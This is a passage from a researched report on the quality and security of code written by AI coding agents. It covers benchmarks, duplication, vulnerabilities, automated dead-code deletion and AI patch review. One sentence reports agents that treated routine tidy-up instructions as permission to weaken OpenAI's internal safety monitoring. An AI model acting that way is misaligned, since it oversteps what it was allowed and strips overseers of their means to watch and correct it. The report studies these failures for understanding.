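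### What better instructions change

Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that told agents to avoid needless checks, trivial wrappers, deep nesting and very large functions. They tested it on three OpenAI models:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
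| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

Such guidance reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third, and it reduced initial erosion by more than half with GPT-5.5. The abstract of the paper's May 2026 version gives a maximum of a third for both, which is too low for erosion. Elsewhere the paper gives a maximum of 62.3%.

The prompt made the agents' initial code cleaner but mostly didn't stop it from getting worse. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first and last checkpoints. This prompt and another, which asked for a plan first, raised costs by 12.1% on average, and GPT-5.5 solved noticeably fewer checkpoints with either of them.

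These models are no longer the newest. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, still listed nothing newer than GPT-5.5 in October 2026. But *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) ran 35 of the 36 problems on four newer models, all smaller or cheaper: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. By then, agents' pass rate on the hidden tests was close to its maximum.

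After each step that changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify them. A control group got the same general instructions after each step, but no measurements:

| Model | Final erosion with general instructions only | Change when the tool also listed complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 |
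| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 |

Newer models can still write badly eroded code, but specific feedback almost eliminated the erosion. The general instructions had already helped, especially with Haiku, whose erosion would have been about 0.43 without them.

Part of the improvement came from splitting functions. In the 225-line example, an agent could divide `handle_request` into two functions of 49 lines, with complexities of 6 and 7. That would cut erosion from 0.80 to zero without changing the program's decisions. When Chapados and colleagues reversed such splits, only 8–18% of the difference remained for three of the models. Total branching in those models' programs also fell by 14–21%, so the programs did become somewhat simpler. The researchers found no clear effect on correctness but couldn't rule out a small loss when they combined these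 reports with reports on test coverage.

### Passing tests as the main goal

Developers and benchmarks mostly judge an agent's work by whether it passes tests, and a program with five copies of a function passes as easily as one with a single copy. Writing a new version of a function may also be safer for the agent than changing the original, since a change could break something else. Training on such tests could plausibly produce agents that duplicate code, but nobody has shown this directly.

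*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes two features of training that might also make code longer. Models that learn from human ratings often earn better scores for longer answers. One popular method for training models on problems with checkable answers accidentally favours length, especially in wrong answers. According to the review, nobody has studied how either feature affects code quality.

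The feedback experiment indirectly supports this. The agents wrote less tangled code once something other than tests counted. When the tool reported only the lines that the agent's own tests had missed, erosion rose for three of the four models, so asking only for better tests seems to have made the code more tangled.

### Abandoned attempts and needless checks

An agent often tries several things before it finds one that works. It might add a line that prints a value, write a small script to reproduce a bug, or start a fix and then abandon it. Any of this code that it doesn't remove ends up in the pull request.

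This is rare, at least in successful work. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 successful attempts by 18 models to fix problems in established Python projects. They removed each block of changed code in turn, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They then traced each unneeded block back to the step in which the agent had written it.

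The agent wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded blocks as part of what it presented as the fix, and only 154 blocks while exploring or debugging. Failed attempts may leave more unneeded code, but the study didn't include them.

Most unneeded blocks weren't dead code either. The researchers had a language model write extra inputs for 3,559 of them, and 89% changed what the program did on at least one input. The other 11%, roughly 3% of all the code blocks the agents wrote, were checks that made no detectable difference. Even these may be worth keeping, since the second administrator check in `remove`, from the previous section, would probably have counted as one.

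Goel and colleagues applied the same method to the fixes that the projects' own developers had written. The comparison depends on what counts as needed:

| A block is needed if removing it... | Unneeded blocks, agents | Unneeded blocks, developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour that the developers' fix has | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behaviour the extra inputs can detect | 2.2% | 3.0% |

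Agents do slightly better than developers in the top and bottom rows and worse in the middle row. The middle row favours developers because it compares their fix with itself. If an agent handles an unusual input in a different but equally sensible way, that does not count in its favour. Results also varied widely between models, and three Gemini Flash models left more unneeded code than developers even by the measure in the top row.

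The median model's changes still had 2.33 times as many lines as developers' changes, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. When the researchers planted small bugs in the code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

These results look much better for agents than the SlopCodeBench results, probably because the tasks were different. Fixing a bug in an established project takes a few small edits to a structure that people designed. In SlopCodeBench, the agent designed the structure and had to keep working within it. Larger tasks seem to result in more unneeded code. On a second benchmark, where agents added whole features to existing projects, about 20% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, as were about 21% of the developers'. Models that solved more of those tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

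*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) matched 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people and also found that most of the differences were too small to matter in practice.

### Whether software as a whole is changing

The most widely quoted figures come from GitClear, a company that analyses developers' work. Its latest report, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the main results:

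| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated code (five or more repeated lines in a row) | +81% |
| Code that hides errors | +47% |
| Calls to other functions in new code | −35% |
| Code that developers moved, often a sign of reuse | −70% |
| Updates to or removals of code more than a year old | −74% |

The last two rows fit the idea that agents add code more readily than they remove or reorganise it. A plausible reason is that deleting an old function might make a test fail, while leaving it alone won't. But there is little direct evidence. In Huang and colleagues' wider set, people removed 25.5 lines on average and agents removed 16.6, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People did remove significantly more blocks of multi-line text, which in Python are often documentation.

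Code that hides errors is related to the needless checks that Goel and colleagues found. Here is an example:

```python
try:
    settings = load(path)
except Exception:
    settings = {}      # hides a missing or damaged file
```

If the file is always there, the last two lines never do anything. If it is missing, the program continues with no settings, without reporting the error. Bill Harding, who runs GitClear and wrote the report, told LeadDev that AI "strongly prefers to write code that won't be labeled as a defect". This is his interpretation, which GitClear's counts can't test.

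GitClear has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells measurements of code quality and AI use. In a separate study, it offers to produce the same figures for readers' own teams. The company has published similar reports for years, including GitClear (2024), which examined 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. Another report covers 211 million lines, in which duplicated code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025, according to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*.

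A bigger problem is that before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. According to LeadDev, a quarter of commits (saved sets of changes) are AI-assisted. If all commits were the same size and the rate of duplication in the others hadn't changed, AI-assisted commits would need more than four times the earlier rate to raise the overall rate by 81%. AI could still explain the whole increase if AI-assisted commits are much larger than others, or if a lot of AI use goes unrecorded. But other things may have changed too, such as the share of work that goes into new projects, where there is little old code to update or reuse.

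Comparing heavy AI users with non-users has a similar weakness. In GitClear's January 2026 study, heavy users produced 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users, and 9 times as much code that was soon rewritten or deleted. GitClear acknowledges that these differences partly reflect who chooses to use AI most.

SlopCodeBench found a much smaller change in the 321 GitHub projects it could compare before and after January 2024. The median project's verbosity rose by 0.002 and its erosion by 0.014. These results are compatible with GitClear's because GitClear counts only new changes, while SlopCodeBench scores whole projects, which consist mostly of older code. Harding also told LeadDev that duplication had recently grown more slowly.

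## Whether extra layers and copies lead to vulnerabilities

Duplicated code makes a program less secure only if the copies contain flaws that an attacker can reach, or if the duplication makes those flaws harder to remove. There is less evidence about whether unnecessary layers have either of these effects.

### A flaw fixed in one copy and left in another

Suppose a project has a function that opens files uploaded by users, and a coding agent later writes a second one without noticing the first:

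```python
def open_upload(name):
    if ".." in name:                  # added after a security report
        raise ValueError
    return open("uploads/" + name)

def load_attachment(filename):        # same job, never fixed
    path = "/".join(["uploads", filename])
    return open(path)
```

In a file name, `..` means "go up one folder", so an attacker who asks for `../passwords` can read files outside the uploads folder. Suppose someone reports this flaw in `open_upload` and a programmer adds a check there. The same attack still works on the agent's function, `load_attachment`, but the report doesn't mention that function and a search for `open_upload` won't find it. The agent's function was no less secure than the original until the programmer fixed only the original.

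CVE-2012-6537 was a flaw of this type in the Linux kernel. Three functions in one file passed data to users without first clearing the memory that held it, so leftover data leaked out. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that the developers needed three patches, each adding nearly the same line to a different function.

### How often a difference between copies is a mistake

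The classic study, *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2009), examined five programs already in use: three written in C# for the insurer Munich Re, a 17-year-old Cobol program at another insurer, and an open-source Java program. The researchers used a tool to look for stretches of code that matched except for a few statements. They then showed the differing copies to the programs' own developers and asked whether each difference was deliberate and, if not, whether it was a fault.

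The programs contained 1,427 groups of clones. The copies differed in 724 groups, and in 203 of those the difference was unintentional. About half of these 203 groups (107) contained a fault. In one typical fault, somebody had added a check for an empty value to only one copy.

Of the 107 faults, 17 could crash the program or lose data, 44 caused other problems that users could see, and 46 caused problems they couldn't see. The researchers didn't assess whether an attacker could exploit any of them. They estimated that the differing lines averaged 48 faults per thousand, near the top of the usual range of 0.1 to 50. But developers had just inspected these lines closely, while the usual range comes from published figures for ordinary code, so the inspection may explain some of the difference.

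*On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, 2016) reports a milder result from three Java programs at a German engineering company. The study counted only faults that someone had reported. The paper states that 17% of the groups with differing copies had contained such a fault, but its own counts (10 of 107 groups) give 9%. Developers who changed one of these clones changed its counterparts at the same time in 85% of cases.

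More copies make it more likely that a fix will miss one. If we treat that 85% as the chance that a programmer who fixes a flaw also fixes any given copy, the flaw survives somewhere 15% of the time with one other copy and 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵) with five. The 56% is probably too high, since a programmer who remembers one copy is likely to look for the rest.

Whether developers know about the copies seems to make a large difference. Wagner and colleagues found seven of the ten faulty groups in the program where developers changed copies together least often (58% of the time). Juergens and colleagues found the lowest rate of unintentional differences in the Cobol program, whose maintainers routinely searched for duplicates when they changed something. A coding agent that never opened the file with the original can't report that it has made a copy.

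### Known vulnerabilities that survive in copies

Other researchers start from a security patch and search for code that still looks the way it did before the patch. Jang, Agrawal and Brumley (2012), in *ReDeBug*, did this for 2.1 billion lines of code, including all the packages in several versions of Debian and Ubuntu. One of their patches was for Expat, a library that reads XML files:

```c
while (ptr != end)    /* before: continues forever if ptr skips past end */
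while (ptr < end)     /* after */
```

Expat's developers fixed this bug in 2009, but the researchers found the old code in 386 other places. For 376 patches, they found 15,546 unpatched copies. Once the code had been indexed, the search took under eight minutes on a desktop computer. An attacker could run the same search on the day a patch comes out.

Their tool left out dead code where the compiler could identify it, but a copy that runs may still be harmless, for example if the program around it never passes it dangerous input. The researchers had confirmed 145 of the copies as real bugs when they published.

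Many such copies come from vendoring, in which developers put a whole library into their own project instead of listing it as a dependency. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) found 17,314 commits that had copied files with known vulnerabilities, 88% of them through vendoring. Where the researchers could see both the original fix and a later change to the copied file, the median delay between them was 640 days. The PointCloudLibrary project contained a vulnerable copy of code from the compression library zlib for nearly nine years. Tools that warn about outdated dependencies couldn't help, because nothing recorded that the project depended on zlib.

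Some of these copies are harmless. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025), which looks for missing security fixes in copies of whole projects, quotes a maintainer of a Linux kernel for phones with ARM processors. That kernel still contains the code for x86 processors, but flaws in that code don't affect it.

These studies are strong evidence that copying spreads vulnerabilities between projects, but weaker evidence about agents, which mostly duplicate functions within one project. Qi and colleagues examined 1,646 vulnerabilities that had needed more than one patch. The patches were for different projects or different versions of a program in 830 cases, and for different places in the same version in only 30. The low count doesn't show that duplicates within a project are harmless, because developers often fix several copies in one patch, and the count leaves out copies that nobody has noticed.

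Agents' duplicates are also harder to find. ReDeBug looks for nearly identical text, so it would miss `load_attachment`. Newer tools can find some rewritten copies. *VulCoCo* (2025) combines a search for similar functions with a language model that checks whether the flaw is still there. In radare2, a tool for analysing software, it found a flaw copied from the `file` program. Earlier tools had missed it because someone had changed the names and layout. By June 2025, maintainers had accepted 75 of the fixes its developers submitted.

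Looser matching causes more false alarms, though. *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024) gives an example of a function whose vulnerable and repaired versions differ by a single argument. A tool that tolerates small differences can easily report the repaired version as vulnerable.

### Whether copied code is worse than other code

If copying made code insecure in general, cloned code should have more vulnerabilities per line than other code. *Security Vulnerabilities in Categories of Clones and Non-Cloned Code* (Islam, Zibran and Nagpal, 2017) tested this on 34 open-source C programs with two tools that scan for risky code. Clones made up 7% of the lines but had 17% of the warnings from one of the tools, Flawfinder.

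Most of that gap comes from two unusual programs. Atlas had a third of all the Flawfinder warnings in cloned code, and Sdcc had 3.5 million lines with almost no warnings. Without them, clones account for 10% of the lines and 13% of the warnings. In a program-by-program comparison, neither tool showed a significant difference between cloned and other code.

They did conclude that the problems in clones were more severe. But their measure adds up the severity of all warnings per thousand lines, so it also rises when there are more warnings. The result was also only just significant (p = 0.0494). Wagner and colleagues cite an earlier study of four open-source projects in which most bugs had no significant link to clones, and clones had fewer defects than other code.

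Removing duplicate code wouldn't stop flaws from recurring, since programmers also make the same mistake independently. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes how researchers turned past mistakes into 135 rules and searched the Linux kernel for violations. The search flagged 22,568 places, and the researchers checked 400 of them and confirmed 246 as real vulnerabilities.

A copied line seems to be about as risky as any other line. Copying adds risk when somebody fixes a flaw in one copy but misses another. This risk is greatest in code that handles untrusted input, because attackers can use the unfixed copy to exploit a flaw that is already public.

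### Layers that do more than their callers expect

The best-known flaw of this kind is Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021. Log4j is a Java library for writing log messages, and most programmers who used it just wanted to record text. But it also had a feature called lookups, which replaced specially formatted expressions in a message with values, such as the version of Java. One type of lookup used JNDI, a Java system for finding objects by name, which could fetch an object from another computer.

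Many programs contained a line like this:

```java
log.error("Login failed for " + username);
```

An attacker could type `${jndi:...}` as the username, with the address of their own server in place of the dots. Log4j would contact that server while writing the message, and in many cases would then load and run the attacker's code.

A developer reading that line would have no reason to expect a network connection. More generally, *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) expects flaws where parts of a program depend heavily on each other, because developers may call someone else's module without understanding its security assumptions. Each layer also tends to add options, some of which may be on even though nobody in the project chose them.

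Log4Shell is a poor argument against layers as such, however. Most large programs need a logging library, and if they wrote to files directly, each would have its own logging code to maintain. The vulnerability came from one feature of the library, lookups in log messages, which few programs needed. Log4j's developers first restricted these lookups, but this wasn't enough in some configurations, and they then removed them in version 2.16.0. People who couldn't upgrade could delete the JNDI lookup class from their copy of the library.

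### Layers that enforce a rule

Other layers look just as unnecessary but protect something:

```python
class Documents:
    def read(self, user, doc_id):
        doc = database.get(doc_id)
        if doc.owner != user:
            raise PermissionError
        return doc
```

This class is a thin wrapper around one database call and has only one version. An agent told to simplify the code might well remove it and let each page of the website call `database.get` directly. If three pages show documents, each now needs its own ownership check, and a programmer who adds a fourth may not know that it needs one.

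Removing a layer can therefore create the kind of duplication that lets flaws survive. Some developers deliberately copy files to make a program faster or smaller, for example by avoiding the overhead of an abstraction. He et al. found this motive in 191 of the 3,660 file-copying commits whose reasons they worked out.

You can tell the two kinds of layer apart by checking what the layer enforces and who else relies on it. A layer enforces something if it rejects, cleans, limits or records what passes through it.

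| Layer | What it enforces | Who relies on it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DiskStorage`, the storage class with one implementation | Nothing | One program, which could call `write_file` | Remove it |
| `Documents` | Only owners can read a document | Three pages | Keep it |
| A wrapper that rejects very large uploads | A size limit | One page | Remove it if that makes the code clearer, but move the limit into the page |
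| A function that formats dates | Nothing | Forty pages | Decide on convenience, since security isn't at stake |

It helps to apply the test to each option as well as to the whole layer. A great many programs relied on Log4j, but its message lookups enforced nothing and hardly anyone relied on them.

The second question can be hard to answer from the code alone. For example, a search would miss the caller of `check_payroll`. The first question is usually easier, and if the answer is a security rule, the code must still enforce that rule even if the layer is removed.

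### How much complexity adds once you account for size

Security experts often call complexity the enemy of security. If they are right, needless layers and tangled functions should make vulnerabilities more likely even when they add few lines. Shin and colleagues tested this on the Firefox browser and on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, each with more than two million lines of code. They compared files in which developers had later fixed a vulnerability with files that had no known vulnerabilities, using 28 measures of three types:

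- **complexity**, such as the number of lines, branches and connections to other files
- **churn**, meaning how often and how much a file had changed
- **developer activity**, such as how many people had worked on a file

Vulnerable files were longer and more complex on almost every measure, which seems to support the experts' view. In Firefox, a statistical model that used only complexity flagged 22–34% of all files, and these included 76–86% of the vulnerable ones.

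But the flagged files were the big ones, and they contained 74–85% of all the lines. Someone who has to read the code cares about lines, so the researchers also calculated how much reading the model would save compared with picking code at random:

```
reading saved = (share of vulnerabilities in the flagged files
                 − share of lines in the flagged files)
                / share of vulnerabilities in the flagged files
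```

For example, if the flagged files contain 86% of the vulnerabilities and 80% of the lines, the saving is 6/86, or 7%.

| Measures used | Reading saved, Firefox | Reading saved, Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | −3% to 7% | 7% |
| Churn, developer activity, or all three types | 16% to 42% | more than 28% |

Once you account for size, complexity adds very little to predictions of where vulnerabilities are. In the worst case, the complexity model was slightly worse than choosing lines at random. How often a file changed and how many people had changed it were much better predictors.

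The study can't fully separate size from complexity, because one of its complexity measures is the number of lines. It also covers only known vulnerabilities, and people looking for flaws may look harder at files that change a lot. None of its measures identifies an unnecessary layer. Even the best models were unreliable for judging individual files, because fewer than 5% of the files they flagged had a known vulnerability.

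For a reviewer, this means an extra ten-line wrapper probably adds about as much risk as ten other lines in the same place, unless it does something unexpected. The link with churn is a reason not to let agents reorganise working code, although churn may only be a sign of code that is difficult for other reasons.

### What scans of agents' merged code have found

If untidy code quickly led to insecure code, there should be some sign of it in the changes that projects have accepted from agents. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) covers 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents in 206 Python projects. The researchers ran SonarQube, a code scanner, before and after each merge and counted the new warnings.

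About 84% of the pull requests added no warnings. The rest added 1,190:

| Type of warning | Number |
|---|---|
| Code that is hard to maintain | 1,059 |
| Security hotspots, which a person should check | 83 |
| Bugs | 48 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0 |

The agents wrote untidy code, but the scanner found little in it that affected security. The most common maintenance warnings were for repeated pieces of text, overly complex functions and unused function parameters. Most hotspots involved encryption or folders that any user can write to.

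Differences in how many warnings the agents added mostly reflected how much code they changed. Copilot's pull requests added 235 warnings and Devin's added 99, although the two agents had about the same number of pull requests. Per thousand changed lines, the differences among the five agents weren't statistically significant. One pull request from Cursor added 233 of that agent's 331 warnings. The study didn't include any fixes by people, so it can't show whether agents are worse than people.

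*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) did make that comparison, with 33,596 pull requests from the same five agents and 4,027 from people. For 8,933 of them, a program searched the added lines for patterns that suggest one of eight types of weakness, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's.

Agents were significantly less likely than people to include passwords or other credentials (0.9% against 2.2%) and to use commands that run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%). None of the eight types of pattern was significantly more common in agents' code. An unusually high share of Claude Code's pull requests contained these patterns (9.5%), but its pull requests were also much larger than anyone else's. Per line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

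Kraishan also checked whether developers later reversed a merged change:

| Author | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and they did so in opposite directions. An average for "AI code" would hide this difference between the two agents.

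The reasons for the gap are unclear. People choose which agent gets which task, so Codex may have received easier ones. About 70% of the agents' pull requests came from projects that supplied none of the human pull requests. The count of reverts relies on the wording of later commits to the pull request's most-changed file, so it could include reversals of someone else's work. Both studies also draw on the same collection of pull requests, AIDev. The pull requests in Kraishan's study date from December 2024 to July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

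A scanner warning doesn't show that a flaw has been exploited, or even that one exists. An early version of one of Kraishan's patterns, for file paths that an attacker could manipulate, also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count about 150-fold. The corrected pattern matches code that joins a path inside the call that opens a file. In the uploads folder example, it would probably flag `open_upload`, which is now safe, and miss `load_attachment`, which joins the path one line before opening the file and has no check.

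## Whether a person should approve every removal

Scanners can flag a safe function and miss an unsafe one, so a person has to check their results. Tools and agents that propose deletions also make mistakes, so the most cautious policy is to have a person approve every removal. For part of its code, Meta instead merges automatic deletions that nobody has read.

### What a person may know about the code

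Code rarely shows who depends on it. Lunn learned about the industrial PCs with old 3Com cards only because the person who maintained them wrote to a mailing list. A company may also have a contract to support a file format that no customer has used for months. Or it may keep an odd-looking delay in its code because of an outage that only a few engineers remember.

Feature flags are a common example. A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off for some or all users, and Uber uses flags to release features in its apps gradually. Once a feature is on for everyone, the flag and the old version usually have no further purpose. But Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan (2020), in *Introducing Piranha*, note that teams sometimes keep the flag as a kill switch. For example:

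```python
if flag_is_on("live_map"):     # on for every user for months
    show_live_map()
else:
    show_plain_list()          # hasn't run since the rollout
```

If the live map starts crashing the app, Uber can use a flag to turn the map off from its servers. Without the flag, users would have to wait for a new version. A tool can't distinguish this kind of kill switch from a flag that somebody forgot to remove, because the code looks the same, but the person who added the flag probably can.

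Approval also makes someone responsible for the result. An approver who may have to explain a deletion later has a reason to review it carefully. At Knight Capital, nobody was responsible for checking the technician's work.

An agent may also interpret a request to tidy up too broadly. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's internal safety monitoring.

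### Why approval can fail

Approvers have limited time. According to *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026), the speed of large open-source projects has always depended on how fast people can review code. Agents that write code faster therefore don't speed up a project on their own, and they can overwhelm its reviewers. Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory management code, stepped back from that work in November 2026. He complained that AI slop already wastes too much time, "and we're only at the start of this" (*Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, Tom's Hardware).

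People also start to approve things by habit. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users of its coding agent had accepted about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Code review is different because a reviewer can read a whole change and ask for evidence, while a permission prompt covers only one action. But reviewers have reacted mildly to agents' redundant code, which suggests that they may become less attentive to pull requests too.

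An approver may have no more information than the tool. Barik and colleagues had trouble finding owners for old flags because some of the people who created them had changed teams or left Uber. Asking the right people may not help if they answer without looking at the code, as probably happened with Debian's change to OpenSSL.

Waiting for approval can also give old code time to spread. According to Google's *Large-Scale Changes*, engineers tend to use existing code as examples when they write new code, so they can end up copying code that is queued for deletion. Coding agents also learn a project's conventions from its files and could plausibly make this worse.

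### Automated deletion at Google, Meta and Uber

Google, Meta and Uber built their dead-code removal systems before coding agents became common. Google's is Sensenmann (Norman, 2023), Meta's is SCARF (*Automating dead code cleanup*, 2023), and Uber's is Piranha.

| System | Evidence that code is unused | Who receives the proposal | Merged without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensenmann | No program includes the library, or the program hasn't run for a long time | Engineers, as a code review | Nothing that Norman mentions |
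| SCARF | Nothing refers to the code, and logs show no use | Engineers, as a code review | Deletions in some programming languages |
| Piranha | A flag has had the same value for every user for weeks | The flag's author | Nothing |

#### Sensenmann

Google's build system records which libraries each program uses, and Google's internal programs write a log entry whenever they run. Sensenmann combines the two. Suppose the records look like this:

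```
main1       ran this morning       uses lib1 and shared
main2       last ran a year ago    uses lib2 and shared
lib2_test   runs every day         uses lib2
```

Sensenmann marks `main1` and everything it uses as alive, and proposes deleting `main2` and `lib2`. The test for `lib2` runs every day, even if nobody needs `lib2`. If test runs counted as use, Sensenmann could only delete untested code. It therefore treats a library and its test as depending on each other, and keeps or deletes them together. The match between a test and its library is often a guess based on their names.

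Some programs look dead but aren't. Engineers may keep one as an example of how to use a library, or run it somewhere that produces no logs. Google keeps a list of such exceptions so that Sensenmann doesn't propose deleting them again.

By 2023 Sensenmann was submitting more than 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. Google has tens of thousands of engineers, so even if only 20,000 shared the reviews, each would see about one proposal every 20 weeks, which is unlikely to cause approval fatigue. The bigger problem was resistance from engineers who didn't want a machine to delete their code. Norman's team put a lot of work into the change descriptions, which had to give reviewers enough information but be short enough that they would read them.

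#### SCARF

Meta's system starts from a map of which pieces of code refer to which, and adds records of what people actually use. This helps with code that a program chooses while it runs:

```python
pages = {
    "/home/": HomePage,
    "/photos/": PhotosPage,    # the logs show no requests
}
```

SCARF needs logs as well as the map to tell whether anyone opens the photos page. If the logs show that nobody does, SCARF can propose deleting the entry and then the code behind it. The logs have to cover a long enough period, as with any tracing in production.

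SCARF also searches for the code's name as text and keeps the code if the name appears elsewhere. Meta accepts that this keeps some dead code, because wrong deletions are a more serious problem. A search like this would probably have saved the class that three tools removed from SAP's application, since a configuration file contained its name. It wouldn't find `check_payroll`, because the program builds that name from two parts.

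Over five years, SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines in over 370,000 change requests, an average of about 270 lines per request and 1,400 requests a week. The true total may be considerably higher, because the abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), a research paper about the system, gives 104 million lines for a single year.

Engineers review many of these requests, and Meta uses the mistakes they catch to improve the analysis. For some programming languages, which Meta doesn't name, it trusts the analysis enough to merge deletions without a person approving them. SCARF can also delete database tables automatically, which is riskier than deleting code because version control doesn't store a database's contents. Meta has a reason to accept that risk, since it wants to delete user data it no longer needs.

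Meta acknowledges that some wrong deletions have reached the live product and that other safeguards exist to catch them. It doesn't say how many there were, how long they lasted or whether any removed a protection. People have a larger role when Meta shuts down a whole product. According to Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023), SCARF works out the deletion order and engineers guide it through the steps.

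*Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) lists large efforts to delete dead code among the company's practices, although only 0.52% of code changes had the word "dead" in their title or tags. Engineers can also earn a badge for deleting 100,000 lines, which encourages useful cleaning but gives them no reason to question a large deletion.

#### Piranha

Piranha looks for flags that are on for everyone or off for everyone and that nobody has changed for a period each team chooses, such as eight weeks. Every week, it writes a change that removes each stale flag and the code that can no longer run, and sends it to the flag's author. The author can accept the change, edit it, or reject it and mark the flag as still needed. A second program reminds authors who haven't responded.

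By March 2020 Uber had used Piranha to remove about 2,000 flags. A newer version, PolyglotPiranha, also makes other large changes to code, but according to the project's description, *piranha*, Uber still uses it mainly to remove stale flags.

#### What these systems show about approval

None of the three announcements gives the share of proposed deletions that engineers accept. Norman reports only that acceptance rises as the system improves. Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, since a 99% acceptance rate could mean either that the tool is very accurate or that reviewers have stopped reading the changes.

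Google built its system to have less code to maintain, Meta to delete data as well as code, and Uber to make its apps easier to work on. Security was not the main goal for any of them, but Barik and colleagues do mention that a fault in Uber's flag system could switch old code back on, much as Knight's reused flag did.

The systems' success also doesn't show that a coding agent can safely delete code without approval. Sensenmann and SCARF trace references and read logs, so an engineer can check why they marked something as dead. An agent may have done the same, or it may have deleted a function only because the function looked unnecessary.

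### AI reviewers on the Linux kernel

If people don't have time to read every change, another AI system could read it first. The most public test of this is in the Linux kernel project. Gushchin announced a system on March 17, 2026, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. It used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at the time, and Google paid for the computing.

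Sashiko divides a review among several specialised roles. For example, one examines the overall design, while others look for security flaws, mistakes in handling memory and other resources, or errors that occur when two parts of the kernel run at once. It uses instructions written for particular parts of the kernel and works in several stages to reduce false alarms.

Within days, the memory management maintainer Andrew Morton proposed requiring people who submit patches to respond to Sashiko's comments. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Stoakes and other maintainers objected. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft engineer who works on Linux, Morton pointed out that about 60% of the reviews found actual bugs. Stoakes replied that this was the share of reviews, and that the share of individual comments that found bugs was lower.

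The share of reviews that find a real bug can be much higher than the share of comments that are right. Suppose each review contains three comments, and each comment has the same independent chance *p* of being right. The probability that a review finds at least one real bug is then 1 − (1 − *p*)³. If that probability is 60%, *p* is only about 26%, and a maintainer reads nearly three wrong comments for every right one.

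Sashiko's documentation gives a more optimistic estimate, based on a limited number of manual checks, that fewer than 20% of the findings are false. It describes most of the false ones as a "gray zone". With three comments per review, a 20% error rate would mean that 99% of reviews contained a real bug, far from Morton's 60%. The two estimates must measure different things, or the manual checks weren't typical.

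The developers tested Sashiko on bugs that were already in the kernel, so human reviewers had missed all of them by definition. The documentation also suggests that Sashiko is "in some sense" better than people because they missed every bug, but the test leaves out the bugs that people caught before a patch was merged.

Sashiko may also find a bug on one run and miss it on the next. Running several models can help. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that Kicinski has secured a budget for Meta's models and that the developers run multiple frontier models on each patch to filter out invented problems. Keeping only the problems that several models report reduces false alarms, but it discards any real problem that only one model noticed. For a deletion, it may be better to show a person every warning about a lost protection, because checking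 a false alarm takes a few minutes, while overlooking a lost protection can do much more harm.

Torvalds supports the use of AI reviewers. During a dispute over Sashiko in July, he called AI a useful tool and wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). Linux was still short of human reviewers, as Stoakes's decision four months later shows.

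### AI audits with a person at the end

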